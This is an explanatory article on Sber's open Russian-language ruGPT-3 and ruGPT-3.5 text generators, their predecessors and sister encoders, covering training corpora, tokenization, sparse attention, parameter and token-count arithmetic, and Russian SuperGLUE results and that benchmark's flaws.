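# Sber's ruGPT-3 models and early open Russian-language language models, 2020–2021

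## Russian language models before ruGPT-3, and how Sber came to release its own

ruGPT-3 is a family of Russian-language text generators modelled on GPT-3, a system that the American company OpenAI described in May 2020. Two teams at the state-controlled Russian bank Sber (also known as Sberbank) built the family in 2020 and 2021: SberDevices, which makes the bank's voice assistants and home devices, and Sber AI. They published the models' weights, so that anyone could download and run them. There are four sizes, Small, Medium, Large and XL, with 125 million, 355 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters. SberDevices has since become SaluteDevices, and the publishing account sberbank-ai is now ai-forever, so the same models turn up in the literature under several owners' names.

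### Language models in brief

A language model calculates, from the text so far, how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A token is usually a word or part of a word. To write, a program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, or weights, which are the millions or billions of adjustable numbers used in the calculation. Training adjusts them slightly after each batch of existing text, to raise the probability of the tokens that really came next. Nobody has to label the text by hand, so developers can train on hundreds of gigabytes of it.

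A model of this kind is a decoder, which works from left to right, so each token can draw only on the tokens before it. An encoder takes in a whole passage at once, so each token can draw on the tokens on both sides. Google trained BERT, the encoder it released in 2018, to fill in hidden words. Encoders suit tasks such as sorting reviews into positive and negative or judging whether two sentences mean the same, but they are poorly suited to writing a continuation.

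*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes several ways to apply a trained model to a task, which differ in how many examples they need. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands, and changes its parameters. In few-shot use, the parameters stay fixed, and the user puts some examples, usually 10 to 100, into the text that the model is to continue. In zero-shot use, the parameters also stay fixed, but the user gives only an instruction and no examples.

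The standard measure of how well a model predicts text is perplexity. Take a test text of n tokens, and let p₁ be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually stands first, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. Then

perplexity = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(−1/n) = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

If a text has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means the model was on average as uncertain as a blind guess among four tokens. Lower perplexity is better, but only between models that share a test text and a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If another tokenizer split the same passage into six tokens and the whole passage still had a probability of 1/64, the perplexity would be 2, even though the prediction was no better.

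### GPT-3, the model Sber imitated

Brown and colleagues trained eight decoders of increasing size, each on 300 billion tokens. They named the four smallest Small, Medium, Large and XL, and called the largest, with 175 billion parameters, simply GPT-3. Sber later reused the names and sizes of the four smallest.

That model's perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text older than the modern internet, was 20.5, while the previous best for a model not trained on the collection was 35.8. GPT-3's performance on other tasks without fine-tuning was more surprising. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it answered 64.3% correctly with no examples and 71.2% with a few dozen, while an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for such questions reached 50.1%. GPT-3 was weak on some tasks, scoring 49.4%, no better than chance, when judging whether a word has the same meaning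 in two sentences.

The GPT-3 paper gave reason to doubt that much of this would carry over to models as small as Sber's. On a hard test of whether one sentence follows from another, Brown and colleagues found that every model below 175 billion parameters scored almost exactly at chance, even with examples. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, adding examples raised the largest model's accuracy by about 10% and cut the smallest model's by almost 20%. The AI Index (2021), Stanford's yearly survey of the field, likewise noted that GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, mostly lacked the ability to take on new tasks from few or no examples. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, more than any ruGPT-3 model, and Sber's Large is some 230 times smaller than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

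Russian users faced two further obstacles. The first was that OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights. From June 2020 people could apply for access to a service that took in text and sent text back, and in September Microsoft announced an exclusive licence to the model itself. The second was that 93% of the words in GPT-3's training text were English. GPT-3 also reused GPT-2's tokenizer, which OpenAI had built on almost entirely English text, and Brown and colleagues suspected that this caused the model's poor translations into Romanian. Russian, which uses a different alphabet, was unlikely to fare better.

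### What existed for Russian

The best-developed Russian models before 2020 were encoders. Kuratov and Arkhipov built RuBERT at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, presented it in *Adaptation of Deep Bidirectional Multilingual Transformers for Russian Language* (2019), and released it through DeepPavlov, the institute's open-source library for dialogue systems. Google had published English and Chinese versions of BERT and a multilingual version covering a hundred languages, including Russian. All the languages in the multilingual version shared one vocabulary, so its tokenizer split Russian words into many short pieces.

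Kuratov and Arkhipov kept most of the multilingual model's parameters but replaced its vocabulary with one of about the same size, 120,000 tokens, drawn from Russian Wikipedia and news. Tokens present in both vocabularies kept their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model. A new, longer token started with the average of its parts' embeddings. In the paper's example, "bird" gets the mean of "bi" and "rd". Training then continued on Russian text. The new vocabulary shortened the average test passage by a factor of 1.6, which reduced the computation needed for attention, the step in which the model combines information across tokens, because that computation grows with the square of the passage's length. Reusing the multilingual model's parameters also shortened training. The model reached in 250,000 steps the level that one starting from random parameters took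 about 800,000 steps to reach.

RuBERT's gains in accuracy over multilingual BERT were consistent but small. On F1, a score out of 100 that balances false alarms against misses, RuBERT scored 87.7 to multilingual BERT's 85.5 at spotting paraphrases, 72.6 to 70.8 at judging the sentiment of social-media posts, and 84.6 to 83.4 at finding answers in a passage. Sberbank was one of the project's two funders, and the question-answering data came from a contest it had held in 2017.

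Other encoders followed. DeepPavlov's *Pre-trained embeddings* lists versions for informal Russian, for comparing Russian sentences, and for Russian together with Bulgarian, Czech and Polish, all under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. *A Family of Pretrained Transformer Language Models for Russian*, by the Sber researchers Zmitrovich, Abramov and colleagues (2023), notes that Russian also made up a good share of the training text of large multilingual models from elsewhere, such as XLM-R.

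Less work had been done on text generation. Shatalov and Ryabova complained in *Towards Russian Text Generation Problem Using OpenAI's GPT-2* that most of the existing tools were for English. The Russian ones came largely from individuals. The developer Mikhail Grankin trained two open models, with 124 million and 355 million parameters, and described the work in the repository ru_transformers, under the title *Russian GPT-2*. Grankin started from OpenAI's English GPT-2 and retrained it on 230 gigabytes of Russian text, then on 500 megabytes of Russian classics. Grankin kept most of the network frozen at first and unfroze its layers in stages. As more layers were unfrozen, the larger model's perplexity on the test text, Leo Tolstoy's correspondence with the young Gandhi, fell from about 63 to about 24.

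The equipment was modest. One pass through a sample of the data took 70 minutes on a single Nvidia Titan RTX card and 12.5 minutes on Google's TPU chips. Grankin pointed readers without many graphics cards to a Google programme that lent TPUs free for a month. Another developer published a GPT-2 with 1.25 billion parameters, trained on only about four gigabytes of Russian press. Hobbyists had therefore released open Russian text generators before Sber did, and at least one was as large as Sber's Large or larger. Sber could add computing power and a much larger, cleaner body of text.

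SberDevices later reported a perplexity of 17.4 for its own Medium, which is the same size as Grankin's larger model. The two models' perplexities are not directly comparable, because the tokenizers and test texts differ. Grankin had warned against such comparisons: "The better your tokenizer the worse your perplexity, actually." A good tokenizer covers the same text with fewer tokens, so each one is harder to predict.

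### Sber's project

SberDevices had used text generators in products before GPT-3. *Sber has released the Russian-language model GPT-3 Large with 760 million parameters*, Sberbank's announcement on the Russian technology site Habr, describes how Joy, one of the bank's virtual assistants, made small talk. SberDevices had trained a Medium-size GPT-2 on Russian literature and then on dialogues, and used a ranking step to select the most interesting reply. The team also used hand-written rules to answer the most sensitive questions and a separate model to deflect provocations.

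The bank also had the hardware. Its supercomputer Christofari went into service in 2019 as the fastest machine in Russia and the 40th fastest in the world. It has 1,200 Nvidia V100 graphics cards, 16 in each of its 75 nodes. In 2020 Sberbank's management set aside time on it for a research project to train a Russian GPT-3.

SberDevices' department of experimental machine learning systems led the work. Sber AI's AGI NLP group cleaned the training text, removed duplicates and prepared the test sets. SberCloud, the subsidiary that runs Christofari, adapted the machine's software so that one model could be spread across many graphics cards. In the public code repository, ai-forever's *Russian GPT-3 models*, Anton Emelyanov made 124 of the 137 recorded changes and Tatiana Shavrina made 11. Grankin submitted four bug reports or questions there and proposed one change.

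In its announcement, Sberbank estimated that training GPT-3 Small on a single V100 card would take about six months, and training the 175-billion-parameter model almost 500 years. Renting the hardware for the full model would cost more than a billion roubles, even on the unrealistic assumption that doubling the number of cards halves the time. The estimate for Small was close, since SberDevices later trained its own Small in about a week on 32 cards, equivalent to about seven months on one card. If training time did fall in proportion to the number of cards, the full model would occupy all 1,200 of Christofari's cards for about five months. Other Sber teams were using part of Christofari for speech and vision, so a full-size copy was an unlikely first step, and Sber began with Medium and Large.

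### The contest and the releases

Sber published ruGPT-3 in connection with AI Journey, its series of conferences and contests on artificial intelligence. In an earlier round, programs took the Russian-language exam for school-leavers, including the grammar questions and essay. *Humans Keep It One Hundred* (Shavrina, Emelyanov et al., 2020) reports that the best system scored 69%, compared with a human average of 68%. Shavrina and Emelyanov later wrote code for ruGPT-3, and the new contest again included the exam essay.

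Sber AI ran that contest in autumn 2020 under the title "AI 4 Humanities: ruGPT-3". In the main track, entrants built a prototype on a ruGPT-3 model to solve a business or social problem of their choice. In a special category, AIJ Junior, they had to create a program that could write a meaningful essay on a given topic at final-year school level in four subjects: Russian, literature, history and social studies. The announcement was published while the contest was still open for entries, so it does not list any winners.

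Sber trained three models for the entrants, one Medium and two versions of Large, and put them in the contest repository. The two Large versions differ in their attention layers. In one, every token can attend to all earlier tokens in every layer. The other alternates such layers with sparse ones, in which a token attends to only some of the earlier tokens, which reduces computation. OpenAI had also used a mixture but had not published the exact sequence. The Sber developers wanted the full version as a baseline for measuring how much accuracy is lost in designs that use less computation.

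Small and XL came after the two contest sizes, Medium and Large, according to old versions of the project's README, the repository's introductory page, that survive in other users' copies. The earliest, SberDevices' *ruGPT3Large, ruGPT3Medium and ruGPT2Large*, covers the two contest sizes and a Russian GPT-2 that the team had also trained. SberDevices recommended the GPT-2 over the new models as "more stable and tested". The next version, SberDevices' *ruGPT3-(Small, Medium, Large, XL)*, covers all four sizes, and in it SberDevices recommended either the GPT-2 or XL.

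The stated perplexity of Large also changed, from 16 in the earlier copy to 13.6 in the later one. SberDevices did not explain the drop, which could be due to more training or a different test text. Neither copy is dated. Together they show that Small and XL came out after the contest release of autumn 2020, and the family was complete by the end of 2021, but it is unclear in which months Small and XL were released or which came first.

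## How the ruGPT-3 and ruGPT-3.5 models were built and trained

To make a ruGPT-3 model, Sber's developers gathered a large body of text, split it into tokens, and trained a network to predict the next token. They trained it first on fairly short passages, then on passages of 2,048 tokens. They followed OpenAI's description of GPT-3 closely. Their accounts, published some years apart, give different figures for how much text they used.

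### The text

Sberbank said in its 2020 announcement that the corpus was over 600 gigabytes. It contained Russian literature, the Russian and English Wikipedias, news and question-and-answer sites, public posts from the Russian social site Pikabu, and Omnia Russica, an existing collection of Russian texts. The developers also added material from the code-hosting site GitHub and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow to see how the models handled program code. About nine-tenths of the corpus was in Russian, close to the share of English in OpenAI's corpus.

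Zmitrovich and colleagues describe a different corpus in their later paper, which is 450 gigabytes and contains no code. They list the two Wikipedias, news from sources such as Lenta, Gazeta and Interfax, books and poetry, and the Russian part of C4, a public collection of cleaned web pages.

The smaller corpus may be a revision of the larger one, which Sberbank called a first version and planned to clean further. But Sberbank also said it had trained all three contest models on the 600-gigabyte corpus. Either Sberbank retrained some models later or one of the two descriptions is incomplete. This uncertainty affects how to interpret Sberbank's examples of Large writing short programs, which the bank attributed to the GitHub and Stack Overflow text.

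### The tokenizer

Sber tokenized text with byte-level byte-pair encoding, the method OpenAI had used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Computers store text as bytes, each of which has one of 256 values. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte and a Russian letter takes two. The method starts with the 256 single bytes as its vocabulary, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, and adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token. It then repeats the search with the new token included. After tens of thousands of rounds, common words are single tokens and rarer words are made up of several. Because the single bytes stay in the vocabulary, the tokenizer can represent any text, including misspellings, other alphabets and code.

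The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. SberDevices set it to 50,257 in its training script for Large, the same size as GPT-2's vocabulary, which consists of 256 bytes, 50,000 merged pairs and an end-of-text marker. But Sber built its own tokenizer, so its merged pairs are mostly frequent Russian letter sequences.

Sber's researchers later compared byte-level encoding with alternatives while preparing mGPT, a sister model for 61 languages. In *mGPT*, Shliazhko, Fenogenova and colleagues (2022) trained five small models that differed only in how they split text. Plain byte-level encoding had the lowest perplexity, 6.94. Three variants with special treatment for capitals, numbers or punctuation scored between 7.99 and 8.43, and splitting text into single characters gave 9.47. The researchers averaged perplexity over characters instead of tokens, so the scores are comparable across tokenizers.

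### Training at short and long context

According to Zmitrovich and colleagues, Small, Medium and Large were trained for three epochs, or full passes through the corpus, in passages of 1,024 tokens and for one epoch in passages of 2,048. For XL, ai-forever reports four epochs at 512 tokens and one at 2,048.

Training on short passages first saves computation, because the amount attention requires grows with the square of a passage's length. The developers then had to train on longer passages, because the models store a separate list of learned numbers for each position, and a model trained only on the first 1,024 positions has nothing useful stored for position 1,500.

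Sber probably used only a sample of the corpus for Large's long-context epoch. The model's main run took about 14 days on 128 graphics cards (GPUs), while the long-context stage, at 2,048 tokens, took "few days on 16 GPUs". A full pass would have covered a third as much text as the main run, so finishing it in three days would have required each GPU to process text about 12 times as fast as before.

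OpenAI repeated its training text much less than Sber did. It trained GPT-3 mostly on web pages and covered less than half of its web collection during training. OpenAI also used higher learning rates, which set the size of the adjustments made to a model at each training step. The rate was 0.0006 for GPT-3 Small and 0.00025 for GPT-3 Large, while Sber started all three of its smaller models at 0.0001.

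| Model | Parameters | Layers | Width | GPUs | Days | Reported perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 125 million | 12 | 768 | 32 V100 | 7 | not given |
| Medium | 355 million | 24 | 1,024 | 64 V100 | 16 | 17.4 |
| Large | 760 million | 24 | 1,536 | 128 V100 | 14–16 | 13.6 |
| XL | 1.3 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 256 V100 | about 10 | 12.05 |
| ruGPT-3.5 | 13 billion | 40 | 5,120 | 512 V100, then 200 A100 | 45, then 20 | about 8.8 |

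Width is the number of values that represent each token as it passes between layers. The A100 is Nvidia's successor to the V100.

The perplexities for Medium, Large and XL come from the same README and were probably measured on the same test text, which ai-forever does not name. If so, perplexity fell by 22% from Medium to Large and by 11% from Large to XL. The figure for ruGPT-3.5 comes from a separate page, where ai-forever says only that it is for Russian. It may have been measured on a different text, so the drop from 12.05 for XL to 8.8 for ruGPT-3.5 does not reliably measure how much better the bigger model was.

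### The size of Large, and what "GPT-3" meant

A model's parameter count follows almost entirely from its width and number of layers. Call the width d. The attention part of a layer has four tables of d × d numbers. The rest of the layer, which processes each token separately, has two tables of d × 4d. Together that makes 12d² parameters per layer. For Large, with 24 layers and a width of 1,536:

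- layers: 12 × 24 × 1,536² = 679.5 million
- token embeddings: 50,257 × 1,536 = 77.2 million
- position embeddings: 2,048 × 1,536 = 3.1 million
- total: 759.8 million

The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. It has four times as many layers as Large and is eight times as wide, so its layers hold 256 times as many parameters (4 × 8²). At two bytes per parameter, Large takes up about 1.5 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary gaming card. The full GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, which is too much for ten of Christofari's 32-gigabyte cards.

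Sber borrowed the name GPT-3 for the design rather than the scale, and even the design was only partly different from GPT-2's. Brown and colleagues name one architectural difference between the two, which is that GPT-3 alternates dense and sparse attention layers. Of the four sizes in the finished ruGPT-3 family, only XL does this. The published Small, Medium and Large models load as ordinary GPT-2 models in Hugging Face's open-source transformers library, and the name under which users download Large ends in "based_on_gpt2".

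### Sparse attention in XL

XL's 24 attention layers alternate between sparse and dense, starting with a sparse one. Each layer has 16 heads, which calculate their own weights for the earlier tokens in parallel. In a dense layer, every head can use all of those tokens.

In a sparse layer, the software divides the passage into blocks of 16 tokens and groups every eight blocks into a window of 128. For example, the token at position 1,000, counting from zero, is in the window that runs from 896 to 1,023. It attends to the 105 tokens in that window up to and including itself. It also attends to one block from each of the seven earlier windows, called a global block because every later token can attend to it. These blocks add 7 × 16 = 112 tokens, for a total of 217, compared with 1,001 in a dense layer.

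XL's attention heads follow eight patterns, because one block in eight would summarize a window poorly if every head used the same one. Some heads use the first block of each window, some the second, and so on, so every earlier token is within reach of at least one head. The dense layer that follows can then combine information from the entire passage.

The pattern comes from *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers* (Child, Gray and colleagues, 2019), a paper from OpenAI. The paper first considers letting each token attend to its near neighbours and to roughly every 128th token before it. This suits images, where a fixed step back lands on the pixel directly above, but text has no such alignment. For text, the paper recommends fixed windows of 128 or 256 tokens, each represented by 8, 16 or 32 of its tokens, and reports better results when different attention heads use different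 representative tokens. XL's settings are within those ranges. With suitable window sizes, the number of comparisons for a passage of n tokens grows in proportion to n√n instead of n².

Sber had reasons to try sparse attention, since OpenAI had used it in GPT-3 and Microsoft had just released a ready-made version in DeepSpeed, its library for training large models. Microsoft advertised it as up to six times faster, with comparable accuracy (DeepSpeed, 2020), but gains that large depend on long passages. In a model as wide as XL, comparing tokens and combining the results accounts for only about 4% of the arithmetic at 512 tokens and 14% at 2,048. Making half of the layers sparse could therefore remove at most about 2% of the arithmetic in most of XL's training and 7% in the last epoch. The time saved may have been larger, since dense layers also move large tables of scores in and out of memory.

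Sber trained a dense and a sparse version of Large partly to find out how much the sparse layers reduce accuracy, but Zmitrovich and colleagues report results for only one version, so the answer remains unclear.

Users could install what they needed for the three smaller models with a single command, but for XL, ai-forever's instructions had them install a particular compiler, build DeepSpeed with a special option and overwrite two files inside other libraries. According to DeepSpeed's documentation, sparse attention ran only on V100 and A100 cards, which are made for data centres, and only with certain versions of Nvidia's software.

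The developer Pavel Rykov removed this obstacle in 2026 by converting XL to the transformers library. Rykov, writing as evilfreelancer, explains in *ruGPT-3 XL 8k* that the converted model computes its sparse pattern from a settings file at startup, without DeepSpeed. At 2,048 tokens, it needs less than four gigabytes of graphics memory.

Rykov also extended the context to 8,192 tokens, in two doublings. XL had no position embeddings beyond 2,047, so Rykov copied the existing ones in order, giving position 2,048 the embedding of position 0, position 2,049 that of position 1, and so on. Stretching the original embeddings over the longer range would have changed all of them and damaged the model's predictions on short passages. Rykov then trained the model on Russian news, with 60% long samples and 40% short ones so that it would not get worse at short text. Both rounds together took about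 six and a half hours on one graphics card.

On test articles from the news site Gazeta, perplexity at 2,048 tokens rose only slightly, from 11.68 before the extension to 11.77 after it. At 8,192 tokens it was 13.00. Extra context normally lowers perplexity, so the extended model can process longer passages but does not seem to benefit from them. This may be because news articles are short, and a long passage may have contained several unrelated ones. The 11.68 may also be artificially low, since Gazeta was one of the news sources in Sber's corpus.

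### How many tokens the models were trained on

The two main accounts of ruGPT-3's training differ on how many tokens were used. According to the README, the dataset contained 80 billion tokens, and Sber went through it several times. Zmitrovich and colleagues give 80 billion as the total over all epochs. If the README is right, Large's main run covered about 240 billion tokens, not far short of OpenAI's 300 billion. If the paper is right, it covered no more than 80 billion.

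The reported GPU time, 14 days on 128 cards, allows a rough check of the token count. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Training on 240 billion tokens would therefore take 6 × 760 million × 240 billion, or about 1.1 × 10²¹ operations, which is about 7 trillion per second per card. For 80 billion tokens, the rate would be 2.4 trillion.

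A V100 can manage either rate, so Large's GPU time does not settle the question. Shliazhko and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter mGPT on 400 billion tokens in 22 days with 512 V100s, or about 32 trillion operations per second per card, which is still below the chip's peak.

The size of the corpus is better evidence. If 450 gigabytes of text yielded 80 billion tokens, the average token was 5.6 bytes long, or about three Russian letters. If the 80 billion tokens cover four epochs, each epoch had only 20 billion, and the average token was over 22 bytes long, or about 11 letters. That is longer than most Russian words and hardly possible with a vocabulary of 50,000. With the 600-gigabyte corpus, the average token would be even longer. Unless Sber trained on only a fraction of its text, the README is probably right.

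XL's training time is also consistent with this. If it trained for four epochs of 80 billion tokens, each card would have performed about 11 trillion operations per second, close to the roughly 10 trillion for the 1.3-billion-parameter mGPT, which Sber trained with the same software.

### ruGPT-3.5

ruGPT-3.5 copies the second-largest model in OpenAI's series. Hugging Face's *ruGPT-3.5-13B / config.json*, a copy of the model's settings, gives 40 layers, a width of 5,120 and a vocabulary of 50,272. By the formula used above for Large, that makes 12.85 billion parameters. (Brown and colleagues print the width of their own model as 5,140, but they also list 40 heads of 128 values each, which makes 5,120.) Sber dropped the sparse layers, and ruGPT-3.5 loads as an ordinary GPT-2 model.

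The developers cleaned the text in two ways, which ai-forever's *ruGPT-3.5 13B* and the mGPT paper describe in almost the same words. To remove duplicates, they computed a 64-bit hash of each text, a short number that works like a fingerprint, and kept only texts with a unique hash. This catches exact copies but misses near-copies, such as a news story that two sites ran with one word changed. OpenAI had used a fuzzier comparison that catches both.

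They then compressed each text with zlib, a standard compression program, and discarded those that shrank unusually little or unusually much. Ordinary prose is moderately repetitive, so this removes texts such as strings of random characters, which hardly shrink, and pages that repeat an advertisement hundreds of times, which shrink to almost nothing. For mGPT, Shliazhko and colleagues kept texts that shrank by a factor of 1.2 to 8. ai-forever gives no limits for ruGPT-3.5, but they were probably similar.

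ruGPT-3.5 was trained in two stages. The first took about 45 days on 512 V100 GPUs and made three passes over a general corpus, which included books, scientific articles and social-media posts according to prog.world's *Sber opened access to the ruGPT-3.5 model*. The second took about 20 days on 200 A100 GPUs and made one pass over code and legal documents, using sequences of 2,048 tokens. ai-forever reports 100 gigabytes of this additional data, while prog.world reports 110 and lists Wikipedia as part of it.

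ai-forever gives the size of the general corpus as both 300 gigabytes and 300 billion tokens. As plain text, these cannot both be right, because the average token would then be one byte long, half a Russian letter. The training time favours the token count. Three passes over 300 billion tokens imply about 35 trillion operations per second per card, close to what Sber achieved with the 13-billion-parameter mGPT on the same number of V100s. The 300 gigabytes may be the size of the compressed files.

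The file history of ai-forever's *ruGPT-3.5-13B* (2023) shows that the weights were in place on 2 May 2023. If the two training stages ran one after the other, Sber must have started training by late February.

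## Sber's BERT-style encoders, and how they and ruGPT-3 scored in tests

Besides its text generators, Sber trained six Russian encoders in three designs: ruBERT, ruRoBERTa and ruELECTRA. Developers train encoders by altering text and having the model repair or detect the changes. They don't train encoders to predict the next token, because the input already includes it.

### The training tasks

The training program for ruBERT and ruRoBERTa hides 15% of the tokens, and the model has to restore them. If it hides the first word of «Кошка сидела на коврике» ("The cat sat on the mat"), the feminine ending of the verb «сидела» shows that the missing noun can be «кошка», a female cat, but not «кот», a tomcat. A decoder would have to predict the noun before it reached the verb.

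ruBERT also learns to judge whether two sentences follow each other. «Потом она уснула» ("Then she fell asleep") could well come after the sentence about the cat, while «Курс рубля снизился» ("The rouble fell"), taken from some other text, could not. ruRoBERTa omits this task and only restores hidden tokens.

ruELECTRA learns to spot replaced words. A helper network fills the hidden places with plausible guesses, producing for example «Кошка сидела на диване» ("The cat sat on the sofa"). ruELECTRA then labels every token as original or replaced, and here only «диване» is a replacement. The advantage is that the model learns something from every token instead of only the hidden ones.

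Sber also combined the two designs in ruT5 and FRED-T5, where an encoder reads one text and a decoder writes another. ruT5 learns by writing out stretches of text that the training program has cut from the input. FRED-T5 practises seven versions of this, with short and long gaps, few and many, and one in which it has to continue a text, as ruGPT-3 does. Zmitrovich and colleagues give these figures:

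| Model | Parameters | Training text | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ruBERT-base | 178 million | 30 GB | 16 V100, 8 days |
| ruBERT-large | 427 million | 30 GB | 16 V100, 20 days |
| ruRoBERTa-large | 355 million | 250 GB | 64 V100, 21 days |
| ruELECTRA-small | 42 million | 70 GB | 4 V100, 7 days |
| ruELECTRA-medium | 85 million | 70 GB | 4 V100, 8 days |
| ruELECTRA-large | 427 million | 70 GB | 4 V100, 10 days |
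| ruT5-base | 222 million | 300 GB | 32 V100, 14 days |
| ruT5-large | 737 million | 300 GB | 64 V100, 21 days |
| FRED-T5-large | 820 million | 300 GB | 160 V100, 35 days, then 80 A100, 5 days |
| FRED-T5-XL | 1.74 billion | 300 GB | 112 A100, 45 days |

Sber's ruBERT is easy to confuse with DeepPavlov's earlier RuBERT. The two were trained on similar text, but Sber used more computing power and larger batches, and it released the first large version. DeepPavlov started from a multilingual model, while Sber apparently started from random parameters, since Zmitrovich and colleagues list starting from a multilingual model as future work.

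ruRoBERTa-large has fewer parameters than ruBERT-large only because its vocabulary is smaller. Both have 24 layers and a width of 1,024. ruRoBERTa's vocabulary has about 70,000 fewer tokens, and 70,000 × 1,024 is 72 million, which is the whole difference. What sets ruRoBERTa apart is the amount of training. It processed 2 trillion tokens, which at the 5.6 bytes per token estimated for ruGPT-3 would be about 45 passes through its text.

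ruELECTRA-large had far less. It trained for 400,000 steps on batches of 48 passages, each at most 512 tokens long, which comes to about 10 billion tokens, or 40 billion if each of the four cards had its own batch of 48. Its poor results in the tests below are therefore weak evidence against the design.

### Russian SuperGLUE

The main test was Russian SuperGLUE, which *RussianSuperGLUE* (2020) introduced as the first benchmark for general-purpose Russian language models. Its nine tasks include deciding whether one statement follows from another, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, and telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The overall score is the average across tasks, out of 100. The table shows this score and results from two other tests, RuCoLA and Gazeta, which are explained below.

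| Model | Type | Russian SuperGLUE | RuCoLA accuracy | Gazeta ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ruBERT-base | encoder | 60.3 | 74.5% | – |
| ruBERT-large | encoder | 61.7 | 75.9% | – |
| ruRoBERTa-large | encoder | 68.1 | 80.8% | – |
| ruELECTRA-medium | encoder | 52.4 | 74.1% | – |
| DeepPavlov's RuBERT | encoder | 57.6 | 72.6% | – |
| XLM-R-large (multilingual) | encoder | 63.9 | – | – |
| ruGPT-3 Small | decoder | 43.8 | 53.9% | 17.28 |
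| ruGPT-3 Medium | decoder | 46.8 | 55.8% | 19.27 |
| ruGPT-3 Large | decoder | 50.5 | 56.8% | 19.66 |
| ruT5-large | both | 68.3 | 74.3% | 20.12 |
| FRED-T5-XL | both | 75.2 | 77.4% | 22.95 |
| Humans | | 81.1 | 84.1% | – |

More than doubling the size of ruBERT raised its score by only 1.4 points. ruRoBERTa-large has layers of the same size as ruBERT-large's but scored 6.4 points higher, most likely because it was trained for longer and on eight times as much text.

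ruRoBERTa-large beat ruGPT-3 Large by 17.6 points, but the two did not take the test in the same way. Zmitrovich and colleagues fine-tuned the encoders, ruT5 and FRED-T5 on each task's training examples. They describe the ruGPT-3 test as zero-shot: a program writes out every possible answer as a text, the model calculates the perplexity of each text, and the program picks the lowest.

PARus, one of the nine tasks, shows how this works. Each item has a statement and two possible causes or effects. In one that Iazykova, Bystrova and colleagues (2021) quote in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Rule-Based Heuristics in Solving Russian SuperGLUE Tasks*, party guests are hiding behind the sofa, and the cause is either that it was a surprise party or that it was a birthday party. The program could join statement and cause with "because" and compare the two sentences. Suppose, with invented numbers,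 that both sentences begin with the same eight tokens, whose log-probabilities add up to −24. The four tokens of the surprise ending add −8 and the four of the birthday ending add −11:

- surprise party: exp(32 / 12) = 14.4
- birthday party: exp(35 / 12) = 18.5

The program correctly picks the surprise party. But perplexity is averaged per token, so the choice also depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. If the birthday ending had six tokens and the same total of −11, its perplexity would be exp(35 / 14) = 12.2 and the program would pick it, although the model still gives it the lower probability. The wording also affects the choice, and Zmitrovich and colleagues list the templates they used for the other models but not those for ruGPT-3.

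A fine-tuned encoder needs none of this, because it has trained on 400 such items to read the statement with one of the causes and output 0 or 1. The 17.6-point gap therefore reflects the training on examples as well as the design of the models. YaLM, a decoder with 3.3 billion parameters from the Russian company Yandex, scored 71.1 after P-tuning, more than any encoder in the comparison. P-tuning uses the training examples to adjust some extra input vectors and leaves the model itself unchanged. YaLM is over four times the size of ruGPT-3 Large, so size may also explain part of its higher score, but the result shows that a decoder could do well on these tasks.

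### Were the ruGPT-3 scores really zero-shot?

Zmitrovich and colleagues copied their ruGPT-3 scores from the benchmark's public leaderboard in September 2023 rather than running the tests themselves, and there are signs that those scores came from fine-tuning after all. They match, task by task, the scores in *Russian SuperGLUE 1.1* (Fenogenova, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2022). That paper also presented software for training and testing models, which had just added support for ruGPT-3. The leaderboard labels only XL "few-shot".

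*MOROCCO* by Malykh, Artemova and colleagues (2021), a comparison of models' speed and memory use, also suggests that ruGPT-3 was fine-tuned. It reports tests of ruGPT-3 Small and Medium from five different initializations each. Repeating fine-tuning makes sense because it usually adds an output layer that starts from random numbers, whereas picking the answer with the lowest perplexity needs no random initialization.

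If ruGPT-3 was fine-tuned, it did worse than the encoders despite having the same kind of training. Much of the gap comes from a single task, RuCoS, in which a model completes a sentence about a news article with a name from the article. ruGPT-3 Large scored about 21, below the 25 that Iazykova and colleagues got by random guessing. DeepPavlov's RuBERT scored only 32 on the early leaderboard, but 84 when Zmitrovich and colleagues fine-tuned it again. ruGPT-3 XL scored 67 when given a few examples. The early test software probably handled this task badly, and the ruGPT-3 scores were never updated.

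On the eight tasks other than RuCoS, ruGPT-3 Large and DeepPavlov's RuBERT both average 54.2. ruRoBERTa-large still clearly leads with 66.0, but its lead shrinks from nearly 18 points to about 12. ruGPT-3 XL scores higher than Large overall, 53.5 to 50.5, but lower on these eight tasks, 51.9 to 54.2.

### Problems with the benchmark

Almost every model in the comparison scored exactly 66.9 on RWSD, a task about what a pronoun refers to. A typical item says that a trophy does not fit into a suitcase because it is too large, and the model has to say whether "it" is the suitcase. The right answer is "false" for 103 of the 154 test items, or 66.9%. Zmitrovich and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they submitted "false" for every item because none of their models did better. ruGPT-3 Large gave varied answers and scored 63.6, lower than if it had always answered "false". Humans scored 84.

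The benchmark's maintainers had already fixed other faults. In the original version, one model scored almost 99% on the word-meaning task, where humans scored 75%, and Fenogenova and colleagues suspected that the answers had leaked. They built a new test set from recent news, on which the best model scored 72.9% and humans 80.5%. They also rebalanced the yes-or-no questions, where 80% of the answers had been "yes".

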